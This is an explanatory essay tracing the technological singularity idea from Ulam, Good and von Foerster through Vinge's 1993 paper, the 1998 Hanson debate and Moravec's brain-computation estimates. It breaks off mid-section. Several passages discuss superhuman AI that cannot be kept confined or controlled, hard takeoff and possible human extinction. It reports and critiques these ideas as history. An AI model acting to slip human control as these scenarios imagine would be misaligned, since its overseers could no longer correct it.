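# The Technological Singularity from Vinge and Moravec to Kurzweil's Three Books

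## Where the idea came from and the terms it needs

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point in the near future at which machines or enhanced humans come to exceed human intelligence, with an abrupt change in history as the result. Three writers gave the idea its best-known forms. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. Hans Moravec is a roboticist who spent most of his career at Carnegie Mellon University. Ray Kurzweil is an inventor whose companies made reading machines for the blind, speech recognition software and music synthesizers. Their main texts on the subject are these:

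- 1976: Moravec, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, an essay
- 1979: Moravec, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an article in the magazine *Analog*
- 1983: Vinge, a short column in the magazine *Omni*
- 1988: Moravec, *Mind Children*, a book
- 1990: Kurzweil, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, a book
- 1993: Vinge, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium
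- 1998: Moravec, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, an article
- 1999: Moravec, *Robot*, and Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, both books
- 2001: Kurzweil, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, an essay
- 2005: Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near*, a book

Moravec was writing about the subject seven years before Vinge's column, and Kurzweil's first book came out three years before Vinge's best-known paper. Vinge uses "Singularity" to mean the arrival of superhuman intelligence, while Kurzweil uses it to mean a period of very fast technological change. The word is older than either use and came from mathematics and physics, where it had rather different associations.

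### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or stops behaving smoothly. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. Its value grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero, and it is undefined at zero itself. If a function models something in the world, the model fails at the singularity, and a different model is needed from that point on.

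In physics, *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a spacetime singularity as a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure. Specialists still disagree about the exact definition, but by the most widely accepted criterion, a spacetime is singular if a particle or an observer can follow a path in it that ends after a finite time and cannot be extended. A black hole is a region from which nothing can escape, including light, and it typically has a singularity at its center. Its boundary is the event horizon, and what happens inside the horizon cannot affect anything outside it.

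In his *Omni* column of January 1983, the earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge called the coming change a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Nobody outside a black hole can see in, though strictly this is because of its horizon and not the singularity behind it. Vinge meant that people living before the transition cannot know what lies beyond it. His comparison does not involve a quantity that becomes infinite, whereas the mathematical use of the term describes a curve that climbs past every bound at a definite date. The shape of the curve has no bearing on whether anyone can foresee what comes afterward, so a steep curve is neither evidence for Vinge's barrier nor necessary for it.

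### Three kinds of growth

Arguments about the Singularity rely heavily on growth curves, and three kinds of growth are easy to confuse on a graph. Let x be a quantity, t time, and dx/dt the rate at which x grows.

Growth is exponential when its rate is proportional to the amount already there. If dx/dt = x and x starts at 1, then x = e^t, which doubles every 0.69 units of time forever. The quantity becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date, and no date is special. The "knee" where an exponential curve seems to turn upward depends only on the scale of the graph.

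In double exponential growth, the exponent grows exponentially. For example, 2^(2^t) takes the values 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 at times 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, but the quantity is still finite at every date.

Hyperbolic growth is different in kind because the quantity grows without bound in a finite time. Suppose dx/dt = x², again with x = 1 at the start. This is easiest to solve by following 1/x. Its rate of change is −(dx/dt)/x², which equals −1, so 1/x falls steadily from 1 to zero at t = 1. Hence x = 1/(1−t). The quantity is 2 at t = 1/2, 4 at t = 3/4 and 8 at t = 7/8. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit in before t = 1.

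| Growth | Rule | Solution | Doubling time | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dx/dt = x | x = e^t | Constant | No |
| Double exponential | dx/dt = x ln x | x = e^(e^t) | Shrinks | No |
| Hyperbolic | dx/dt = x² | x = 1/(1−t) | Halves at each doubling | Yes, at t = 1 |

Only the hyperbolic curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense. All three curves can fit a short run of noisy data about equally well, so an author's choice of curve may determine whether there is a singular date. Kurzweil's equations for his law of accelerating returns depend on this choice.

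### The population formula of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population in *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*. It is a famous real example of such a curve, and its singular date is very close. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, and they began from the ordinary account of population growth. If births minus deaths run at a constant rate per head, growth is exponential. Biologists usually add that crowding lowers the rate, since more animals compete for the same food, and the population then levels off, as it does with fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes.

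The authors proposed that human beings may do the opposite. People communicate, and so they can form coalitions and in the end play against nature as though they were a single player. A larger population might then mean a more capable coalition, better living conditions and a higher rate of growth per head. They let the rate rise with the population N, which gives an equation of the form dN/dt = a·N^(1+1/k), and left the data to fix k. From 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, they obtained k = 0.99. That makes the exponent almost exactly 2, the same as in the example above. The fitted formula is

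N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99,

where τ is the number of years left before the date 2026.87. The typical deviation from the data was about 7 percent across nearly two thousand years. Under this formula the next doubling always takes about half of the time that remains.

The date 2026.87 is Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster and colleagues called it doomsday and referred in passing to the "interesting singularity" due then. The precision was partly a joke, since their margin of error was five and a half years either way. They noted that the formula, run backward, puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, far longer than any estimate of the age of the universe. But they argued seriously that technology had always kept up with population, so nobody should count on famine to stop the growth. They predicted that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "will be squeezed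 to death." As a remedy, they proposed birth control, with an average family of just over two children.

The formula gives a world population of about 1.7 trillion for early October 2026, some five weeks before its doomsday date, while the actual population is a little over eight billion.

The population growth rate stopped following the formula decades before total population did. Under the formula, growth should have risen from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 2.1 percent in 1980 and 3.7 percent in 2000. The actual rate was higher than the formula's in the 1960s, peaked at around 2 percent, and then fell. The faster growth of the 1960s kept total population from falling behind the formula for decades. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that it was still ahead in 1994. It fell behind within a few years and has not come near the curve since. A fitted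 curve can therefore keep matching the totals long after growth has stopped following it, and a check in 1990 would have seemed to confirm a law that had stopped working twenty years earlier.

The immediate cause of the failure was a fall in birth rates. World fertility is now not far above two children per woman, close to what the authors had asked for, without any worldwide mechanism to enforce it. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, attributes the hyperbola to a loop in which more people produced more technology, and more technology supported more people. In his account, the loop broke once population growth slowed, but artificial intelligence might restore it by turning money directly into researchers. That is a conjecture, but a new hyperbola would need some product of technology that itself makes more technology.

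### Von Neumann's conversation

The first known use of "singularity" for a turning point in human history came two years before the doomsday paper. It appears in *John von Neumann*, a memorial article by Ulam (1958) for his friend, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design the first electronic computers and died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. He wrote that this acceleration seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

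The sentence is Ulam's summary of one conversation, written after his friend von Neumann's death, and it doesn't make clear which of them supplied the word "singularity". It doesn't mention machines, superhuman intelligence, a mechanism or a date, though many later accounts treat it as a prophecy of intelligent machines. The sentence just before it concerns a different worry of von Neumann's, that people might one day lose interest in science. Vinge quotes the passage as a forerunner of his own idea, but he judged that von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

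Ulam probably had the mathematical sense in mind. On the next page he jokes that von Neumann's knowledge of history let him forecast events by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation is a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is already known, and a singularity is a point that can block this extension. On this reading, the metaphor describes a point where extrapolation from the past fails. Ulam was also somewhat critical of such forecasts. Von Neumann correctly guessed most of the events that led to the Second World War, but after the war he wrongly thought another calamity was imminent.

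### Turing's test and Good's explosion

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, in which he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a practical test. In the Turing test, a person exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a computer. A machine passes if its answers are humanlike enough to deceive the judge. The test measures resemblance to a person in conversation and sets no standard for intelligence above the human level. In 1951 Turing did consider that possibility, remarking that thinking machines would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

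Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave a reason why it would not take long. He made the argument several times, and as early as 1959 he wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that a good enough machine could design a better one and that an "explosion" would follow, ending in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described a route to this explosion. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a human baby, then, for a little more money, one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it for a better design. He guessed the date would be 1978.

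The version that everyone quotes is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
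5. The first such machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did.

The opening of Good's argument is stronger than its conclusion. A machine that surpasses every human designer can certainly build something better than people could, but it may not be able to build something better than itself, and each improvement may not make the next one easier. Suppose that every generation of machines is twice as able as the last. If each also needs half the time to design its successor, starting from one year, then infinitely many generations take only two years in total, and growth is hyperbolic. If the design problems get harder as fast as the designers get better, every generation takes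 a full year and growth is only exponential. If the problems get harder faster than that, progress becomes very slow. Good called the explosion unquestionable without choosing among these cases. In a note to the 1962 essay, he had defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which is a large claim but doesn't require infinite growth. He also allowed in that essay that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely.

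Later writers often quote the passage without its closing condition, which changes its meaning. Good opened the 1965 article by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he clearly wanted it built. But the condition makes the benefit depend on keeping the machine under control, and it relies on the machine to explain how. A machine that is not already docile has no obvious reason to explain this. Good did not say how to make a machine docile, although in 1959 he had written that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

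### Moore's law and the units of computing speed

Good's argument includes no timescale. Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil all based theirs on the progress of computer hardware, especially Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, an engineer who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year. In 1975 he revised this to a doubling every two years, which multiplies the count by 32 in a decade and by about a thousand in twenty years. Moore's law describes the industry's record, and nothing in physics requires the trend to continue. The law originally referred to component counts, but many authors also use the name for growth in computer speed or in the amount of computing a dollar buys, and the three have not always grown at the same pace.

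Moravec measures computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step of a program. Kurzweil uses calculations per second, or cps. Processors differ in how much work they do in one instruction, but for rough comparisons an instruction and a calculation can be treated as the same, so 100 million MIPS is about 10^14 cps.

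## Vinge's singularity: superhuman intelligence and the limit of prediction

Vinge first encountered the idea as a problem in writing fiction. Early in his career he offered a story about a person of superhuman intelligence to the magazine editor John W. Campbell, who turned it down, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. An author can invent a character who is stronger or richer than himself, but to give a character better thoughts than his own, he would have to think of them first. Vinge later applied the same problem to the future as a whole.

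### From the *Omni* column to *Marooned in Realtime*

In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge recalled that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He had realized that soon after anyone built a human-equivalent intelligence, people would no longer provide the creative impetus, and what followed would be in some sense unknowable. He presented this idea in a column of about 900 words for *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

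In the column, he wrote that the Singularity already worried science-fiction writers. If greater intelligences were coming soon, nobody could extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, an author needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Vinge found another way around the problem in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the sequel to *The Peace War* (1984). Both novels were nominated for the Hugo, a science fiction award, according to Blaschke's introduction to an interview with Vinge. The characters have devices that enclose them in a bubble where no time passes, so they can travel forward in time but not back. A few hundred of them emerge after the twenty-third century and find the Earth empty of people. Those who left just before the disappearance have by far the best technology, but even they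 cannot agree whether humanity turned into something greater or was wiped out by an enemy. Vinge never shows the disappearance itself, only the rapid technological progress before it and the empty Earth long afterward.

The trouble these writers had is weaker evidence about the real future than Vinge thought, because a novelist needs to know the characters' motives and inner lives, while a forecaster may need only a few broad facts about them.

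### The argument of 1993

Vinge gave the full argument in March 1993, at a symposium in Ohio that NASA sponsored. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. His starting premise was that technology can produce such an intelligence, and he saw four ways in which it might happen:

- Computers might "wake up" with superhuman intelligence.
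- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain itself.

The number of routes made Vinge more confident, since any one would be enough. That reasoning holds only if the routes can fail separately. He acknowledged that computers, networks and interfaces all depend largely on better hardware. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), a reprint with additions he wrote in 2003, extends this to biology, which depends on hardware indirectly. A long stall in hardware would therefore hold back all four routes.

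Vinge's next premise was that hardware would keep improving. He cited Moravec's *Mind Children* for the steady improvement of the previous few decades and based his thirty-year prediction largely on that trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, always counting from the present. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty-year prediction, which people usually quote, ended in 2023, but the 2030 limit is still four years away.

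Vinge considered powerful hardware necessary but not sufficient. He expected the software to take many false starts, so self-aware machines would probably arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. He also reported that experts disagreed about how powerful a brain is. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held a workshop on building a machine that thinks. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest existing computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most scientists believed, which might leave computers short by as much as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years from 1992, the smaller gap would close in 2012 and the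 larger one around 2058. An error about neurons could therefore put the date well outside Vinge's window even if hardware kept improving at that rate.

Vinge then argued that superhuman minds would speed up progress, including progress in making still better minds. This is Good's intelligence explosion, and Vinge supported it with a comparison from evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try out each variant in the real world. People can try things out in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a similar gap between themselves and people. The first step might surprise even the researchers, who might only be adjusting the parameters of a model after earlier versions had shown no sign of intelligence. Vinge thought the world might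 be in a post-human era a month or two later, or even a day or two.

Robin Hanson, an economist who organized an online debate on the paper in 1998, took this to mean that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster, and he thought history was evidence against it. Growth had sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, while the processor, the human brain, ran at the same speed throughout. During that century, computers became vastly faster, but growth hardly changed. In an email exchange (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney suggested that computers might matter only once their total power exceeded that of all human brains. Hanson answered that even then, with hardware improving at its usual pace, output might double every two years. That would be roughly ten times as fast as the world economy grows now, but he doubted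 it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young advocate of building such machines, had offered a faster model, in which human-equivalent computers take two years to double their own speed and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. In this hyperbolic version of Good's explosion, speed becomes infinite after four years. Hanson pointed out that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time of computer hardware. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the model to illustrate feedback, not as a technical argument. Neither he nor Vinge had a measurement of how intelligence affects the rate of progress, and Vinge based his estimate of days and months only on the evolutionary analogy.

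Vinge's fourth premise was that nobody could stop the process. If the Singularity can happen, he wrote, it will, even if every government understands the threat and fears it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. Those advantages are a good reason to expect people to keep trying, though they have no bearing on whether the attempts will succeed. The argument also depends on his claim that no agreement could bind all the competitors, which he made without examining any actual treaty or ban. Vinge doubted that people could keep superhuman minds safely confined, and he thought human extinction possible. He rejected Good's picture of a docile machine, writing that a machine that intelligent would be no more a tool of humankind than people are tools of rabbits.

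Vinge wrote that people might still choose better starting conditions for the singularity, since small things set off even the largest avalanche. In 2003 he added that the value of planning may depend on how fast the change happens. In a "hard takeoff", the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, and in a "soft takeoff" it takes decades or perhaps more than a century. His worst case was a hard takeoff during an arms race between two states, with the equivalent of decades of espionage taking place in the last few hours. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) listed Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* as a soft takeoff scenario.

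Vinge therefore called the event a Singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He considered superhumanity its essence. Without superhuman minds, he expected rapid progress to end in "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in a 1969 book about a coming golden age and the end of progress. In 1998 Vinge agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that even nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom, would not bring a singularity by itself, because the design problems would become too hard for human designers. A transition to superhuman minds would be a Singularity in his sense even if it took a century.

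### Weak and strong superhumanity

In Vinge's terms, a mind of human quality that only runs faster has weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity also differs in kind, and he admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like. To show that speed alone is not enough, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, a figure he used elsewhere in the paper, those thousand years would take just under nine hours. He allowed that the answer might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

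Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence dealt only with the weak kind, and that considering the strong kind would give a better idea of the world after the Singularity. He guessed that strongly superhuman entities could communicate at widely varying rates, some far beyond those of speech or writing. They could also copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to fit the problem. He doubted that ordinary ideas of good and evil would apply to such entities, because those ideas assume isolated, lasting minds with limited communication between them.

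Strong superhumanity also complicates the hope of living forever. A mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, so an immortal mind has to keep growing, and it may eventually feel little sympathy for the person it once was. In *Singular Visionary*, a Wired interview, Vinge and Kevin Kelly discussed a mind a million or a billion times larger than the original, which would resemble its old self about as much as an adult resembles a fertilized egg. Vinge agreed with Kelly that this sounded like birth, but added that it was also "the end of Kevin Kelly".

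The 1993 argument also has a gap between weak and strong superhumanity. Faster simulation, which was Vinge's reason to expect acceleration, yields only the weak kind. The prediction limit requires the strong kind, because very fast human minds would be hard to keep up with but would still have familiar motives. The argument therefore works only if fast minds of human quality can design minds of higher quality. Vinge's dog example doesn't support this step, since no amount of extra time would enable a dog to design a human being.

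Max More, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 debate, found human-level machines fairly plausible but a quick move from there to superintelligence much less so. Vinge replied that in his experience most people had more trouble believing in the human-level machine. That may well be true of his audiences, but it doesn't show that superintelligence would quickly follow.

### Intelligence amplification

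Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could also come from joining people to computers and networks, which he called intelligence amplification, or IA. He argued that this should be easier than building machines that wake up, because the hardest development problems are already solved in people and nobody would first have to work out what a mind is. IA was also happening without anyone planning it, because every improvement in finding and sharing information adds a little to natural intelligence. He claimed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. That is a modest standard, since such tests measure what people can do without help.

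Most of Vinge's proposals for intelligence amplification (IA) needed only the computer science of 1993. He wanted some chess tournaments to admit teams of a human and a computer, hoping this would encourage IA research as tournaments open to computers had encouraged AI. In 2003 he reported that the chess champion Garry Kasparov had developed matches between computer-assisted players, though as far as Vinge knew, general tournaments still did not allow such teams. He also suggested displays and controls that would let human intuition guide searches that programmers usually left to the machine alone. He thought programs that advise decision-makers should also take guidance from them. He wanted networked teams to have their own "Rules of Order" to keep a group focused on a problem and use each member's expertise without a clash of egos. He also wanted people to have access to computers away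 from a desk. He thought the Internet was advancing fastest of all and might bring on the Singularity before anything else.

Vinge also proposed connecting electronics to living tissue. Engineers could already connect nerves to silicon chips, which was useful for artificial limbs. Even at 100 bits per second, a direct link to the brain would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise had to pick their words from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would need an enormous web of very precisely placed electrodes. Adding a new channel while keeping the existing ones would be much harder. Vinge therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains would develop with the electronic connection already in place.

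Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would be the safe way to the Singularity, but he had given up that hope by the end of the paper. One early reader warned him that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. Vinge also pointed out that millions of years of deadly competition had shaped human nature, so a mind built from nothing might be kinder than an enhanced person. He still recommended IA research because it might give people more options.

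### Unknowable, or only hard to forecast?

When people finally examined Vinge's theory closely, they criticized the prediction limit more than any other part. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. Moravec and Good were invited but did not comment. Two weeks of open discussion followed in September 1998 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group devoted to improving human beings through technology.

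Vinge began his replies by reducing his position to two claims: that another few years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that this intelligence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He denied that anything had to become infinite and conceded that the word "singularity" wrongly suggested this. He called the second claim the mild form of his view and still thought it very credible. He also continued to support, by intuition, a strong form in which superhumans would be completely unknowable.

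The usual argument for the strong form is that a superhuman mind would be to people as people are to insects, and insects understand nothing about people. Finney replied that insects probably do not understand anything at all, so the analogy should be about something they can do, such as form a working model of their surroundings. A butterfly avoids large animals, which is sensible because some people try to catch it. Fleas, lice and roaches have long done well alongside people. These insects' models are crude but work at their own level of detail. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some simple things about superhuman behavior while missing nearly all of the thought behind it.

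This is a fair answer to the claim that nothing can be known, but it isn't very reassuring. Insects evolved their instincts over many generations of contact with large animals, whereas people have no experience of superhuman minds. A roach's model of a kitchen doesn't include poisoned bait, and a crude human forecast might leave out something just as important.

Hanson objected to animal comparisons more generally, because people can reason abstractly and goldfish and insects cannot. He argued that a creature with that ability should be able to understand higher minds at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, and wrote that over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. Perhaps the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no deeper than a human mind, but would have extraordinarily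 good intuition because a vast number of unconscious processes worked beneath it. People already rely on much unconscious thinking, so they can imagine such a creature fairly well.

Hanson's point also bears on the gap between weak and strong superhumanity. If people differ from dogs because they can reason about minds in general, then fast human minds might be able to design better ones, as Vinge's argument requires. But designers who know that much about minds should be able to foresee something about the ones they build, so this case for the explosion also weakens the claim that its results would be totally unknowable. Designing a mind does not mean foreseeing everything it will do. The programmers of a strong chess computer cannot predict its next move, though they can say with some confidence that it will beat them.

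Damien Broderick, an Australian writer whose book *The Spike* (1997) is about the Singularity, had set out three meanings of the word that he took from the researcher Anders Sandberg. Vinge accepted one of them, a wall or "prediction horizon", as part of what he had meant. Michael Lorrey argued on the mailing list that this horizon would recede as people became more intelligent, so nobody would ever reach it. He added that some people probably found the culture of the Internet superhumanly incomprehensible already. Broderick joked that this must be why they used such "awe-struck terms of worship" as geek and nerd. His objection is reasonable, because people who cannot follow what an expert does may still have a good idea of what the expert is like.

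Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would see a horizon, but he kept the word "singularity" because the change would probably be as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, too large for the natural flexibility of the human mind. He also objected that "horizon" suggests the same person continues past it. He compared the change to an embryo's growth into a child, which it is misleading to call mere enhancement. On this account, the limit on prediction applies to people who remain as they are.

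Yudkowsky thought Vinge was right but too abstract. He complained that nobody could debate the idea until someone turned it into a specific model with assumptions to challenge. He also remarked that Vinge had noticed the Singularity rather than invented it, and he was interested in what would happen to the Earth, regardless of what Vinge had meant. He wrote a parody in biblical verse in which each expert sees the Singularity in terms of his own field. Vinge the mathematician finds that it refers to itself and breaks all models, while Hanson the economist finds a revolution that is fast but knowable, like earlier ones.

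Hanson eventually gave up and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This was unkind, since Vinge had also said that the changes would be harder to understand than earlier ones. But Hanson was right that the two-point statement did not include the dramatic claims about speed. He had already decided that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and that their real disagreement was about timing. Most people would grant that a billion years of progress could produce a world beyond present imagination, but Vinge expected such a world within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

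The debate supports the mild form much better than the strong one. Vinge himself made predictions about what would come after the singularity when he described the bandwidth and shifting selves of superhuman minds, and again when he granted the physicist Michael Nielsen's point that some clearly stated goals would remain out of reach even for superhumans. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) used a model of the supply of and demand for capital to forecast that the economy might move to a much faster kind of growth in about a century and a half. That forecast may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on understanding what any superhuman mind thinks. Broad predictions about physical limits or economic growth might still hold after the singularity, but the aims and reasoning of superhuman minds are much harder to foresee.

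The choice between the two forms matters in practice. If nothing could be known about the result, nobody would have reason to prefer one set of starting conditions to another, and Vinge's advice about the avalanche would be pointless. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many intelligent people and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it to shut down analysis. Vinge replied that he enjoyed such speculation, and that in a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death". But nine years later Vinge (2007) returned to the strong form without a new argument for it, telling an audience in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* that events after the Singularity were as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm".

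### Signs that no singularity is coming

From 1993 onward Vinge also described what to expect if he was wrong, which makes his theory easier to test than his claims about the limits of prediction suggest. In the 1993 paper he accepted that the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose might be right that machines cannot have minds, or that neurons might be far more powerful than most scientists thought. In either case he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The world would have very powerful computers and superb signal processing, but no machine would ever develop a mind. He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress.

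Vinge also listed signs that the singularity was approaching. Automation would take over increasingly high-level work, and true technological unemployment would finally arrive. Radical ideas would become commonplace faster. When he began writing, such ideas seemed to take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 they seemed to take about eighteen months, although he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

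By 1998 software worried him more than hardware. In the reply to More he proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", according to which the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the power of its hardware. If E is that effectiveness and H the power of the hardware, then

E = k log H,

where k is a constant. Suppose H doubles every two years. Each doubling multiplies H by two but adds only the fixed amount k log 2 to E. After twenty years the hardware is about a thousand times as powerful, and the software has moved up ten equal steps. Exponential progress in machines would produce only steady, linear progress in what they can do, and no runaway would occur. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software. He had considered the possibility seriously, however. When he ranked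 the outcomes that September, he put a very hard takeoff from widely distributed computing first and a failure to manage software complexity second, ahead of IA. In 2003 he called this the strongest argument against the Singularity.

Repeated disasters in large software projects would suggest that the law held. Vinge saw that this was a poor test by itself, because some projects would also fail on the way to the Singularity. He thought programmers' methods would be more informative. If they kept engineering software in the traditional way, with every step determined, he would bet on failure. If the builders of very powerful systems turned to biological methods that gave good results without complete predictability, the Singularity was probably on its way. He expected that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems as something like animals.

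Vinge's 2007 talk to the Long Now Foundation contains his fullest account of how the Singularity might fail to happen. He still regarded it as the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe, but he asked his audience to imagine elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes and asking where it was. In this scenario, historians call the early part of the century the "Age of Failed Dreams". Software projects fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can disguise the failures and the owners abandon the projects. A fully automatic air traffic system might send a dozen aircraft to the same point at once. Customers then lose interest in faster chips that nobody can use properly, and manufacturers slow down their plans. Moore's law fails even though physics may still leave room for improvement, and research on new materials suffers because it lacks new computers.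 Simple, regular hardware such as data storage is the last to stagnate. People end up with excellent entertainment and very large databases that they cannot fully use.

In Vinge's 1993 account, chips stop improving because engineers cannot design better ones, whereas in the 2007 scenario they stop because nobody has a use for better ones. A slowdown in chip improvement would therefore support the 2007 scenario only if failed projects and falling demand came first.

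Vinge then considered what a world without the Singularity might be like over thousands of years. One possibility was a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, made worse by environmental stress. Another was a long golden age, in which population gently declined and everyone reached a high standard of living. He found a third future much more plausible than the golden age. He called it the "Wheel of Time", in which disasters repeatedly bring down civilization and people rebuild it. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary (2007), the lasting heroes of this future would be archaeologists and "software dumpster divers", who recover lost tools from the ruins. Vinge recommended self-sufficient settlements away from the Earth as protection against the worst of these disasters.

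## Moravec's estimate of the computing power of a brain

Vinge took his dates largely from Moravec, who first worked on the problem while trying to make a robot see. In the 1970s Moravec was a student at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, programming a vehicle with a television camera to find its way past obstacles. The program took several minutes to process each picture, and he often had to process tens of pictures to tell whether a change had helped. Some of the ideas he most wanted to try would have made it ten or a hundred times slower.

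### Raw power or new ideas

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, blamed slow computers for AI's disappointing progress. He compared AI with flight, which birds and bats had shown was possible but which early builders struggled to achieve with weak engines. He argued that "with enough power anything will fly" and that the finer points of aerodynamics could be worked out later. He also noted that intelligence had evolved separately in vertebrates and in the octopus and its relatives, which suggested to him that it was easier to build than people assumed. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, added that his colleagues avoided the subject, partly from wishful thinking and partly from fear for their funding.

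Moravec calculated in two ways how far computers fell short of the brain. The first used vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, so he treated the eye's image as a picture of a million points, renewed ten times a second. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that carries out one simple operation, such as finding edges, so he assumed a thousand operations on every picture, or 10,000 a second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research, took 160 seconds to carry out one such operation on a whole picture, so it was 1.6 million times too slow.

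Moravec's second method counted changes of state. If each of 40 billion neurons can switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second, the brain handles 4 × 10^13 bits a second. Moravec put the PDP-10 at 8.5 million bits a second. The brain's figure is nearly five million times as large, though he gave the ratio as about a million.

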